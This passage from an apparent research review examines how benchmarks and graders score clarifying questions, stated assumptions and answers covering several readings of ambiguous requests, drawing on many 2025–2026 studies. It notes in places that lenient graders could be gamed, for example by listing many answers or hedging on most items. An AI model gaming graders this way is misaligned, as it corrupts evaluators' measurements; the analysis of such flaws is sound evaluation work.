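Ta and colleagues define success as an exact match between one final reading and the hidden one, so an answer with both totals can succeed only if the program happens to assign it to the right reading. In their prompts, they also advise the model to ask about the missing detail instead of answering every possibility. But giving both totals was the best response under the losses assumed earlier for item 1 on a screen.

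Dutta and colleagues do not test answers that cover several readings. They treat such an answer as equivalent to a series of separate answers, each with its own assumption. The user who gets both totals at once would therefore count as having corrected the model, even though the user never did.

The two methods make opposite assumptions about whether users notice mistakes. RegretBench treats the first answer as final, so the user can't object to a wrong assumption. This sets *d*, the chance that the user notices, to 0 in the earlier loss formula. The simulated user of Dutta and colleagues notices every wrong assumption, even an unstated one, which sets *d* to 1. Their AmbigQA prompt tells the model to mention its assumptions, but doing so can't improve the score. So neither test rewards the model for stating an assumption, which helps a real user only by raising *d*.

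### A good question can still lead to a wrong answer

An outcome score doesn't show why a conversation failed. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) separate the decision to ask from the answer that follows. They trained two small models on PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about company finances. In one, a user asks for the percentage change in net sales, the assistant asks which product category, and the user says "Frozen Kefir". The assistant must then find two figures in a table and calculate the change.

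| Model after training | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Correct answer after asking | Both | Correct answer to a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 28% | 19% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 18% | 13% | 36% |

Before training, the models asked for clarification on 0.3% and 5.3% of the ambiguous questions. Training almost eliminated the failure to ask, but most conversations still ended with a wrong answer. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is now using the user's reply.

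However, their figures combine three causes of failure. The models answered only 36–38% of the clear questions correctly when they didn't ask, so much of the failure is probably due to weak table reading or arithmetic. The models may also have asked the wrong question, since the second column counts any question as the right decision, and the simulated user replied "irrelevant" if the model's question didn't resemble the reference question. The remaining failures come from misreading a useful reply, but the study can't show how many there are.

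Su and Healey also trained the Llama model with one-sentence reasons for asking or answering, and supplied such reasons during the test. The model then asked for clarification on 96% of the ambiguous questions, but answered correctly in only 13% of the cases where it asked. Scoring only the decision to ask would have shown a large improvement, but the share of ambiguous questions on which the model both asked and answered correctly fell from 19% to 12%.

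Accuracy on AmbigQA was similarly limited, staying between 60% and 66% under every instruction, including the one that revealed far more of the user's preferences before the model answered. GPT-5.4 often understood which reading the user meant but didn't know the answer.

### How much the simulated user matters

These scores depend on the simulated user's replies. A poor question looks useful if the user reveals too much, and the conversation ends too early if the user accepts a wrong answer.

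Dutta and colleagues compared their restricted user with an ordinary one, a language model given general instructions to play the user. They kept GPT-5.4 as the tested model and changed only the model that played the user.

| Simulated user | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 | Reveals too much | Invents things | Breaks its own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run by GPT-5 | 63.2% | 3.1% | 0% | 5.3% |
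| Ordinary, run by Phi-4 | 45.4% | 2.7% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Restricted, run by GPT-5 | 61.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Restricted, run by Phi-4 | 62.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 4.9% |

When Phi-4, a much smaller model, replaced GPT-5 as the ordinary user, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 18 points. With the restricted user, the same change hardly affected accuracy. A language model judged the three kinds of error, so those rates are approximate, but the difference in accuracy is large. Restricting the user makes results easier to reproduce but not necessarily more realistic, because real users don't answer from a short list.

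RegretBench varies the user's behaviour. A vague user leaves out details, and a contradictory one sometimes gives conflicting information. Ta and colleagues tested two models with each kind of user.

| Simulated user | Qwen 3.5 Flash: success | Qwen: reward | Llama 4 Maverick: success | Llama: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.711 | 0.566 | 0.775 | 0.565 |
| Vague | 0.671 | 0.433 | 0.774 | 0.529 |
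| Contradictory | 0.671 | 0.400 | 0.769 | 0.490 |

The two models tie with a cooperative user, but Llama is clearly ahead with the others. A benchmark that used only cooperative users would not show this difference. More than half of Qwen's loss with the contradictory user comes from extra tokens, because it asks 2.3 questions instead of 1.1. Some of these questions are probably sensible after a confusing reply, and part of the penalty is for user behaviour that the model can't control.

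It is hard to say how common such users are. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for software development, bases its simulated users on three types from SWE-chat's real coding sessions: expert nitpickers, vague requesters and people who change their minds. Together they make up about 80% of that collection. RegretBench has a vague user but nobody who changes their mind, because the hidden reading stays fixed. Its contradictory user gives noisy replies around one true intention, so a model does best by working out that intention. If a real user has changed their mind, the model should instead follow the latest reply.

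### Simulated users compared with people

The largest comparisons of human and simulated users use τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the tasks easier than people did.

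The simulated users gave more complete information at once than people did and rarely showed annoyance. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. This difference matters less for the opening message in RegretBench and AmbigQA, where the dataset supplies an ambiguous request. It could matter a lot for the replies, because a person might write "the usual one" where a simulated user would name the exact period, which leaves the model more to work out.

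More capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried a prompt based on their findings. Some features of the simulated user became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulated user moved GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks between 67.0% and 75.9%. They then had people attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39%. The overall averages were closer, at 50% with simulated users and 45% with people, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Some of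 the difference at each level is due to chance, because the levels were based on only five simulated runs per task, and an agent that failed a task in all five would probably do better in a new set of runs.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%), and its results with simulated users were less predictive for the first group. A benchmark with one kind of simulated user can't reveal such a difference.

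A simulated user can seem human and still be a poor test. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which replays real coding sessions with simulated developers, four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of conversations. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, dropping requirements or approving broken work. The evaluation criteria from SWE-Together detected six of the faults, and those from two other projects detected five and six. The combined scores favoured the simulated users that approved broken work.

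Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new set of criteria that detected all ten planted faults. They chose both the faults and the criteria, so faults planted by someone else would be a harder test. When they evaluated six simulated users on 351 real sessions, none was best on every measure. The simulated user that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the people it represented.

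### A test with real users

M R and colleagues tested most directly whether gains from simulated conversations carry over to people. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask simulated users about missing details in image requests. When the simulated users were patient and the number of questions was fixed, the model recovered 78% of the missing details, up from 28% before training. In a preregistered study, 76 people then described pictures to both versions of the model, which kept asking questions until the person chose to stop.

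The gains carried over. The trained model's final descriptions and images were closer to the target pictures. Its advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered none or one, which suggests the questions caused it.

But the simulation did not match people's patience well. The impatient simulated user stopped after a random number of questions, regardless of how useful they were. Real people answered 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have explained enough. They may also have tired of the trained model's questions, which were about 21 words longer.

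This study also shows how much a score depends on what counts as cost:

| Cost per conversation | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | −43% |
| Words in the dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 | +37% |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds | −18% |
| Tokens produced by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 | −52% |

Training lowered three of these measures and raised the other. Token use fell only because hidden reasoning got shorter, as the text users could see became slightly longer. A score like RegretBench's would therefore improve or worsen depending on whether it penalized hidden reasoning.

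No comparable study exists for RegretBench's reward or for the three counts of mistakes. Ta and colleagues leave validation with people to future work. Dutta and colleagues say their simulated user is not meant to imitate real users, and that their counts may not capture how dissatisfied a real person would be. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout would be a good pair to start with, because they find the right reading equally often and differ mainly in how much they ask and write.

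## What score does an answer to both readings get?

Most benchmarks never hold a conversation. They grade a single reply against a stored answer, and a reply that covers both readings can earn full marks or none, depending on how the grader makes the comparison. Four kinds of grader are common:

- *Containment* passes a response if the gold answer appears anywhere in it.
- A *three-way grader* marks a response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a contradiction of the gold answer makes it incorrect.
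- *Precision* is the share of the answers in a response that match the gold answer.
- *Recall* is the share of all acceptable readings whose answers the response contains.

The table applies them to five responses to item 1, "Total the sales for last month". Where a cell has two entries, the first applies if the gold reading is February and the second if it is the past thirty days.

| Response | Containment | Three-way grader | Precision | Recall over both readings |
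|---|---|---|---|---|
| "120 units" | pass / fail | correct / incorrect | 100% / 0% | 50% |
| "134 units" | fail / pass | incorrect / correct | 0% / 100% | 50% |
| "February: 120 units. Past thirty days: 134 units." | pass / pass | depends on the grader | 50% / 50% | 100% |
| "Do you mean February, or the past thirty days?" | fail / fail | not attempted | undefined | 0% |
| "Taking 'last month' to mean February, 120 units" | pass / fail | correct / incorrect | 100% / 0% | 50% |

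The first and last rows have identical scores, so none of these graders gives credit for stating an assumption. Under the losses assumed earlier for item 1 on a screen, the multi-reading answer was best, followed by the question, the stated assumption and the silent answer. No column ranks them in that order. Containment and recall rank the multi-reading answer first but the question last. If 60% of users mean February, precision ranks the silent "120 units" above the multi-reading answer, with average scores of 60% and 50%.

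### Looking for the gold answer anywhere

Containment takes little compute and needs no language model, but it passes responses that mention the correct answer without endorsing it. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) uses it as the main grader for short factual answers and describes this weakness. If the gold answer is Edward Hopper, the response "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" passes.

The scoring method can change the result substantially. In one of Tran's tests, Mistral-7B had given the same 139 wrong answers twice and then received a message with the correct answer, presented as a retrieved note. Containment scoring counted 71% of the errors as corrected. A language model that read the full responses counted only 25%, because Mistral often repeated the correct answer inside a longer sentence without accepting it. When the user stated the correct answer instead, the two figures were 72%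 and 55%. The gap was largest for Mistral, since Tran's other models mostly gave short answers. The language-model grader Tran tried missed the accuracy threshold set in advance, so it was not a simple replacement for containment.

A multi-reading answer gives 120 as the total under only one reading. A containment check doesn't account for that condition, so it would also pass a response that listed the totals for ten different periods. Training a model against such a grader would encourage long lists. The check also treats two nearly identical questions differently. It fails "Do you mean February, or the past thirty days?" but passes "Do you mean February (120 units) or the past thirty days (134 units)?" under either gold reading.

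A language model can apply much the same rule. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave their grader a question, a correct answer and an incorrect one. They told it to mark a response correct if "ANY part" of the response agreed with the correct answer, and incorrect only if the response agreed with the incorrect answer or contradicted the correct one.

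If item 1 listed 120 as correct and 134 as incorrect, the answer to both readings would meet both conditions. It would probably pass, because the prompt also includes an instruction to accept a verbose response that eventually provides correct information. A clarifying question meets neither condition, but the grader must still choose one of the two labels. These gaps mattered little in the original study, which used questions with clear answers. In a sample of 235 responses, the grader agreed with one human rater on 90% and with the other on 86%, while the raters agreed with each other on 96%.

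An "any part" rule gives longer responses more chances to pass. Ibrahim and colleagues found fewer errors in longer responses, but the difference was only 0.32 percentage points per 100 characters. Longer responses may also be better for other reasons.

### Forbidding contradictions

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, has a stricter grading prompt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, reproduce it in full and call it the de facto standard for question answering. It permits hedging as long as the response includes the gold answer and "no incorrect information or contradictions". Its examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children:

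- A response that says most people would name Malia and Sasha, but that it isn't sure, is correct.
- A response that offers Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, is incorrect.
- "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" is not attempted.

The last example shows how the prompt treats a clarifying question. If the final score is the share of all items answered correctly, "not attempted" counts the same as "incorrect".

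The multi-reading answer is harder to classify. Both figures are correct and labeled with the period they cover. However, the grader receives only the original request and the gold answer, 120, with no list of readings, so it may treat 134 as a contradiction. The closest example in the prompt is the list of possible names, which fails, but those names are competing guesses about one fact. Reasonable graders could disagree about the multi-reading answer, and the prompt doesn't specify which grade is right.

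Another instruction in the prompt allows for rounding, so if the gold answer is "120k", the grader should also accept 115k and 124k. If sales over the past thirty days had been 124 units instead of 134, the grader would probably have accepted either total, and the item would not have distinguished the two readings.

Language models also don't reliably apply the prompt when the gold answer is false. Lee and colleagues replaced gold answers with plausible but false ones and asked 13 models to grade responses that matched the replacements. A grader that followed the prompt would accept every response. GPT-4o accepted only 71% on questions from the collection used to build AmbigQA and 61% on science questions, while GPT-5 accepted more than 99% on both. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the gold answer helped little.

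Something similar could happen with an ambiguous question whose gold reading is the less common one. The grader may go by the answer to the usual reading and reject a correct answer to the other. The parallel is imperfect because the replacement answers were false, whereas a second reading has its own true answer. A benchmark could avoid much of the problem by giving the grader the reworded question, such as "Total the sales for the past thirty days", along with the gold answer.

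### Points off for a wrong answer

A three-way grader can also subtract points for mistakes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) studies questions where a model's own knowledge conflicts with the documents it retrieves. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the best policy is to answer only if the chance of being right is above one half.

For item 1, with *p* = 0.6, the silent answer "120 units" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A question scores 0 if the grader treats it as abstaining, so answering silently scores higher. Under the losses assumed earlier, asking was better than a silent answer for any *p* below 0.85. Subtracting a point for mistakes makes a question worth more relative to a wrong answer, but it gives the model no credit for the answer it could have given after the user replied.

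To stop long answers from passing by accident, Pham Van and Tran use a language model, without access to the gold answer, to extract a short answer from any response that contains a list or has more than four words. A program then accepts the extracted answer only if it contains the gold answer and at most three extra words.

This stops a long response from passing just because it mentions the right name somewhere, but it doesn't fully settle how to score an answer to both readings. If the language model extracted "120 or 134", that answer would pass under both gold readings, because it is only two words longer than either total. If the model extracted only one total, the result would depend on which one.

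Their own system shows how much the handling of lists can matter. Its *selector*, a trained classifier, chooses among candidate answers or abstains. One candidate comes from a reader model whose prompt allows several names, with the most likely first. The main version of the selector took only the first name, while a later version extracted the candidate from the whole answer. In the later version, the score with Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.4 to 30.3 points when the system was set to trust the retrieved context almost completely. At the standard setting, it rose from 35.0 to 36.7 with Llama and from 45.3 to 45.7 with a Qwen model.

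The reader's answers were the same in both versions. The Qwen reader's score barely changed, probably because its answers rarely included lists (1.2% did on another test). A comparison of two models can therefore partly measure how well each model's answer format suits the program that shortens the answers.

### When any hedge counts as success

When a question is ambiguous, *AbstentionBench* passes any response that acknowledges the ambiguity. It counts both asking for clarification and answering each reading as abstention, so the clarifying question and the multi-reading answer to item 1 would get the same grade. The response that states an assumption could pass or fail, because it names one reading without saying that the request has another.

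The grader is prompted to ignore the accuracy and verbosity of the answer, so "February: 7 units. Past thirty days: 9,000 units" would also pass, even if both figures were wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether the model noticed the ambiguity, but the grade doesn't measure whether the user got a usable answer.

The main score is recall, the share of items calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The benchmark also includes clear questions and measures precision, but its builders emphasise recall because they found that models seldom abstained needlessly.

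The grader is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a held-out sample. It caught 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the responses it called abstentions were correctly labeled. GPT-4o was about equally accurate overall but raised fewer false alarms and missed more abstentions. The prompt gives the grader the label that says whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. A grader that relied on this label would tend to count borderline responses to ambiguous questions as abstentions.

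Item 1 might not have been included in the benchmark. The builders included a set of questions that depend on an unstated place but left out the matching set that depends on an unstated time, because most of those have more than one valid answer and the builders saw no need for a model to abstain. The same argument seems to apply to many ambiguous questions they kept.

### Scores designed for several readings

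*ASQA* instead requires an answer to every reading. For this dataset, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) collected paragraph-length answers to 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They argue that users often don't know why a question has several answers, so a bare list may not be enough. For example, France had two rulers in 1830 because of a revolution, and a good answer should mention the revolution.

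The scoring has several parts:

1. *STR-EM* is the share of readings whose short answer appears word for word in the response. It is containment applied to each reading in turn.
2. *Disambig-F1* checks whether a reader could find the right answer for each reading. A separate question-answering model receives the response and a reworded question for each reading, and the score is the overlap between its answers and the correct ones.
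3. *ROUGE-L* measures how closely the response follows the wording of an answer written by a person. Extra text lowers it.
4. The overall score, *DR*, is the geometric mean √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L), so a very low value on either one can't be made up for by the other.

Disambig-F1 gives higher scores to answers that label each reading. For item 1, "120 or 134" gets full marks on STR-EM, but a model that must answer "What were the sales in February?" from that response can only guess. From "February: 120 units. Past thirty days: 134 units", it can find the answer for each reading.

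The table shows results for five kinds of answer. T5 is a language model from 2019. The human rating is the share of points an answer won when the researchers themselves compared answers blind on 45 questions.

| Source of the answer | Words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved Wikipedia passage | 197 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 37.8 |
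| T5 with one passage | 63 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 40.3 | 29.2 | 41.1 |
| T5 with five passages | 72 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| People without the list of readings | 74 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| People with the list of readings | 65 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 88.9 |

Coverage is evidently only part of what makes an answer to several readings good. The Wikipedia passage covers more readings than T5 with one passage, so a score based only on recall would have ranked it higher, but it is three times as long and did no better in the human comparisons. People who had to find the readings themselves covered only about half of the listed ones, yet their answers beat every model's by a wide margin.

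Stelmakh and colleagues report that DR correlates slightly better with the overall human rating than Disambig-F1 does (0.95 against 0.93), a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation is based on six sources of answers, and much of it reflects the gap between people and models. Among the three automatic sources in the table, T5 with five passages has the highest DR score but the lowest human rating.

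ROUGE-L is also a crude check on extra readings because it compares wording, not facts. A made-up third reading may lower the score very little if it is phrased like the reference. A true reading that the reference leaves out lowers the score as much as a false one of the same length.

### Recall for ambiguous questions, precision for clear ones

Saparina and Lapata use recall and precision more directly, as rewards for training. Their method, IntentRL, teaches a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list readings with an answer to each. Let *A* be the set of gold answers and *P* the set of answers the model gives. A program pairs each gold answer with at most one of the model's answers, choosing the pairs that are most similar overall. The rewards are then

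recall = (total similarity of the pairs) / |*A*|, for ambiguous questions

precision = (total similarity of the pairs) / |*P*|, for clear questions.

For SQL, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. For text, it is the overlap in words. Each answer can be used only once, so repeating a correct one doesn't raise the score.

Under the recall reward, the multi-reading answer to item 1 earns 1, and an answer that silently picks one reading earns 0.5. Adding a third total that isn't among the gold answers still earns 1, so the reward doesn't penalize extra readings on an ambiguous question. If the request is instead the unambiguous "Total the sales for February", the precision reward applies. One correct answer then earns 1, and adding a needless second one lowers the score to 0.5.

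If the model can't tell whether a question is ambiguous, giving two answers is better whenever more than half of the questions are ambiguous. One answer earns 0.5 on a question with two readings and 1 on a clear question, while two answers earn 1 and 0.5. Because ambiguous examples are harder and much rarer, Saparina and Lapata repeat them until they make up three quarters of the training data. In the original training set of Abg-CoQA, a collection of conversations about a text passage, only 11% of the questions are ambiguous. Repeating the ambiguous examples probably encourages the model to list too many readings.

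The next table compares the model before training, after supervised training on example answers, and after IntentRL. It covers Abg-CoQA and the text-to-SQL dataset Ambrosia.

| Dataset and method | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | All readings found | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, untrained | 62.3% | 42.7% | 45.5% | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Abg-CoQA, supervised | 48.1% | 70.3% | 20.3% | 77.6% | 70.6% |
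| Abg-CoQA, IntentRL | 78.1% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| Ambrosia, untrained | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Ambrosia, supervised | 68.5% | 75.6% | 58.8% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Ambrosia, IntentRL | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% |

On Ambrosia, IntentRL is at least as good as supervised training in every column. On Abg-CoQA it finds many more readings, but its precision on clear questions is no better than before training, even though the training rewarded precision. A precision of 40.7% with a recall of 90.9% suggests that the model gives about two answers to a typical clear question.

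On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL has a higher F1, which combines recall and precision, than supervised training on ambiguous questions (0.63 to 0.57) but a lower one on clear questions (0.56 to 0.74). Which method is better overall therefore depends on the mix of questions. The test set has 123 ambiguous questions and 932 clear ones, and weighting the scores by those counts puts supervised training ahead of IntentRL, 0.72 to 0.57.

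Saparina and Lapata suggest two reasons why results were better on Ambrosia. Running a query gives an exact reward, whereas word overlap gives a rough one, and the untrained model was already less prone to listing too much on ambiguous SQL questions. Precision did fall on AmbiQT, whose questions are about databases unlike those in training. IntentRL had 66.9% recall and 58.2% precision there, still higher than supervised training's 32.9% and 51.4%.

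A looser measure, *single coverage*, would have hidden much of this progress. It is the share of ambiguous questions on which a system finds at least one valid reading. On Ambrosia, IntentRL scored 92.4%, slightly above the 87.8% of an earlier two-stage system by the same researchers. But 77.5% of IntentRL's queries were right, compared with only 26.3% of the earlier system's.

### Are extra readings the safer mistake?

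Saparina and Lapata defend the low precision by arguing that, where safety matters, listing too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. The losses assumed for item 1 allow a rough check of this argument. On a screen, a second answer carries a penalty of 0.10 whether or not the question was ambiguous. Silently choosing one reading loses 0.40 on an ambiguous question like item 1 and nothing on a clear one. Giving two answers to every question is therefore worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the questions are ambiguous, but only about 12% of those in Abg-CoQA's test set are. If a wrong answer were ten times as harmful, the defence would hold, because the threshold would fall to 2.5%, well below 12%.

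The argument holds only for requests for information, though, because an action like the deletion discussed earlier can't be done in a way that covers several readings. It also compares covering extra readings only with choosing one without saying so, and a clarifying question or a stated assumption would also reveal the ambiguity.

Adding readings is safe only if their answers are right. Nearly half of IntentRL's answers to ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions matched no gold answer. Some may answer legitimate readings that the annotators missed, but a manual review of 30 examples found real errors. The model sometimes stated a valid reading but answered it incorrectly, or wrote only that the question was ambiguous and answered "Unknown".

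Labelling each answer with its reading reduces the harm. In a human evaluation, annotators judged that the stated reading fitted its answer about 90% of the time on both datasets. They were told to ignore whether the answer was correct, on the grounds that a user can more easily reject a wrong answer if the reading is visible. A label does help users reject an answer to a reading they didn't mean, but it makes a false answer more convincing when the reading is the one they meant.

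Saparina and Lapata also compare IntentRL with ACT, a system trained to ask clarifying questions. On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's final answers scored 83.0% for similarity in meaning to the gold answers, and ACT's scored 75.1%. They conclude that listing the readings at once can be more effective than a conversation.

The score in this comparison does not measure the length of a list, the user's effort in choosing from it, or the time the user needs to reply to a question. These are the quantities *k* and *c* in the loss comparison, and they determine which response is better when both lead to the right answer. The systems also use different base models, Qwen3 4B for IntentRL and the older Zephyr 7B for ACT, so part of the difference may come from general ability. A fairer test would train the same base model with each method and count everything the user has to read and write.

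## How do hedged answers distort a comparison of literal and intended readings?

Benchmarks that report rates need a rule for counting hedged answers. The rule matters most when a benchmark tests whether models follow the intended reading or the literal one, because a hedged answer includes both.

Suppose a test has 100 items, and the gold reading of every item is the intended one. Model X gives only the intended reading on 50 items, only the literal reading on 30, and both on 20. Model Y gives only the intended reading on 60 items and only the literal reading on 40. The table shows five ways of counting X's 20 hedged answers.

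| Rule for the 20 answers | X, intended | X, literal | Y, intended | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 62.5% | 37.5% | 60% | X |
| Fail them | 50% | 30% | 60% | Y |
| Half credit for each reading | 60% | 40% | 60% | Tie |
| Full credit as intended | 70% | 30% | 60% | X |
| Count every reading mentioned | 70% | 50% | 60% | X |

The responses are the same in every row, but each rule gives a different value to a multi-reading answer. Failing that answer counts it as being as bad as a wrong one. Half credit counts it as half as bad, which corresponds to *k* = 0.5 when *L* = 1 in the earlier loss formulas. X leads whenever a multi-reading answer gets more than half credit.

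Dropping the hedged answers in effect scores them at the model's success rate on its other items. X's 20 hedged answers would therefore count as 62.5% correct, its rate on the other 80 items, while the same 20 answers from a model that was right on 90% of its other items would count as 90% correct. The rule is also easy to exploit, since a model could score 100% by committing to one reading on the five easiest items and hedging on the other 95.

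In the last row, X's two rates add up to 120% because a response that mentions both readings counts toward both rates. Of the 50 responses that mention the literal reading, 20 also give the intended one, so the 50% is not the share of items on which X misunderstood the user.

### The missing items are not a random sample

Dropping hedged answers can inflate a model's rate, because the model may hedge mostly where it would otherwise have chosen wrongly. Dropping them would be harmless if X hedged at random. But suppose X would pick the intended reading on only 4 of its 20 hedged items if it had to choose. Its rate would then be 54%, below both the reported 62.5% and Y's 60%. To beat Y, X would have to choose correctly on more than 10 of the 20.

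Dropping items for one model also means that the two models are scored on different items. Suppose Y chose correctly on 52 of the 80 items that X answered with one reading, and on 8 of the 20 that X hedged. On the 80 shared items, Y leads X by 65% to 62.5%. Comparing models only on shared items removes this flaw, but it still ignores how X handled the hard items it hedged.

Bias testing offers a close parallel, because researchers commonly discard refusals before measuring bias. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice by giving three small models prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. In one of the two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, while the other two models refused none. Discarding the refusals removed this difference from the data.

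Keeping refusals and scoring them like any other text didn't help. Polite refusals contain almost nothing that counts as offensive under one word list, so the ratio of that list's bias scores for North Korean and American prompts fell from 2.16 to 1.95. This made the group that the model refused more often look less badly treated. All the refusals came from one model, and refusals are not hedged answers, but the statistical problem is the same.

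The size and direction of the distortion vary. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) examines whether models associate their own names with good qualities. Excluding indirect refusals, such as openly random answers, increased the measured self-preference. The exclusions removed 16.7% of trials in one comparison and none in others.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract with the choices they made in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons and then excluding those answers raised the rank correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below because few decisive choices remained. Mahajan and colleagues recommend modelling these answers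 explicitly instead of discarding them.

### Bounds on the missing choices

Statisticians have a simple way to handle missing outcomes without guessing what they were. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits the overall rate into an observed part and a missing part. Applied to hedged answers, the split is

P(intended) = P(intended | one reading) × P(one reading) + P(intended | hedged) × P(hedged).

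For X, this rate is 0.625 × 0.8 + *u* × 0.2, where *u* is the share of the 20 hedged items on which X would have chosen the intended reading. *u* is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, so X's rate lies between 50% and 70%. The width of the range always equals the share of hedged answers. Y's rate is exactly 60%, which is within X's range, so the data don't determine which model more often prefers the intended reading.

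Dropping the items assumes that they are "missing at random", meaning that *u* equals the 62.5% observed elsewhere. Manski says this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It has no obvious justification here, since the model's behaviour determines which answers are hedged.

More items would not solve the problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of such methods, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from sampling error. With 100 items, sampling error widens X's range to roughly 40% to 79%. With 10,000 items and the same share of hedged answers, the range would still be about 49% to 71%.

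Manski notes that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis in 1954 but later considered the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Whether a range is too wide depends on how often a model hedges. If X had given 50 intended, 45 literal and 5 multi-reading answers, its range would be 50% to 55%, and Y would be ahead whatever the five missing choices were.

Extra assumptions narrow the range, but each one makes the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Assuming that X would do no better on the hedged items than on the rest is fairly mild, and it lowers X's upper limit to 62.5%.

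Another option is to combine ranges. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. A benchmark could test a model with several wordings of its instructions and combine the resulting ranges, but only if the wording changed how often the model hedged and not which reading it preferred.

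The bounds describe which reading X would have chosen, not how useful its hedged answers were. A user who received both totals for item 1 may be satisfied whatever the value of *u*.

### Asking the model to choose

A forced-choice follow-up is meant to measure *u* directly. After each multi-reading answer, the evaluator asks, "If you could give only one answer, which would it be?" If X picks the intended reading on 8 of the 20 items, its rate becomes 58%, just below Y's.

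This figure describes how X behaves when told to commit, which it did not do for the user. Being told to commit may also create a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries on a five-point scale and chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, its answers produced a ranking of countries.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with ten models on five tests of social bias. Models chose between two options, such as a man and a woman for a job, with or without a third option, "Prefer not to answer". They measured the gap between the two sides' shares of the choices, excluding neutral answers. The table counts the models whose gap differed by at least five percentage points between the two versions.

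| Test | Neutral answers, range across models | Models whose gap changed |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.4–19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | 0.5–43.6% | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 0–84.0% | 3 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 38.4–98.0% | 6 of 10 |
| BBQ | 80.5–99.7% | 9 of 10 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option has only a marginal effect, but the gap changed in 23 of the 50 cases. Changes were most common on the two tests where models used the option most. On BBQ, all nine changes narrowed the gap, while on RedditBias all four widened it. The BBQ figures are less certain, because some models gave a definite answer less than 1% of the time. Still, when models abstain often, the definite answers they do give are a poor guide to the ones they give when they have to choose.

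Earlier studies also differ on the direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which forced choices became closer to random and another in which cultural leanings grew stronger when the model could answer freely.

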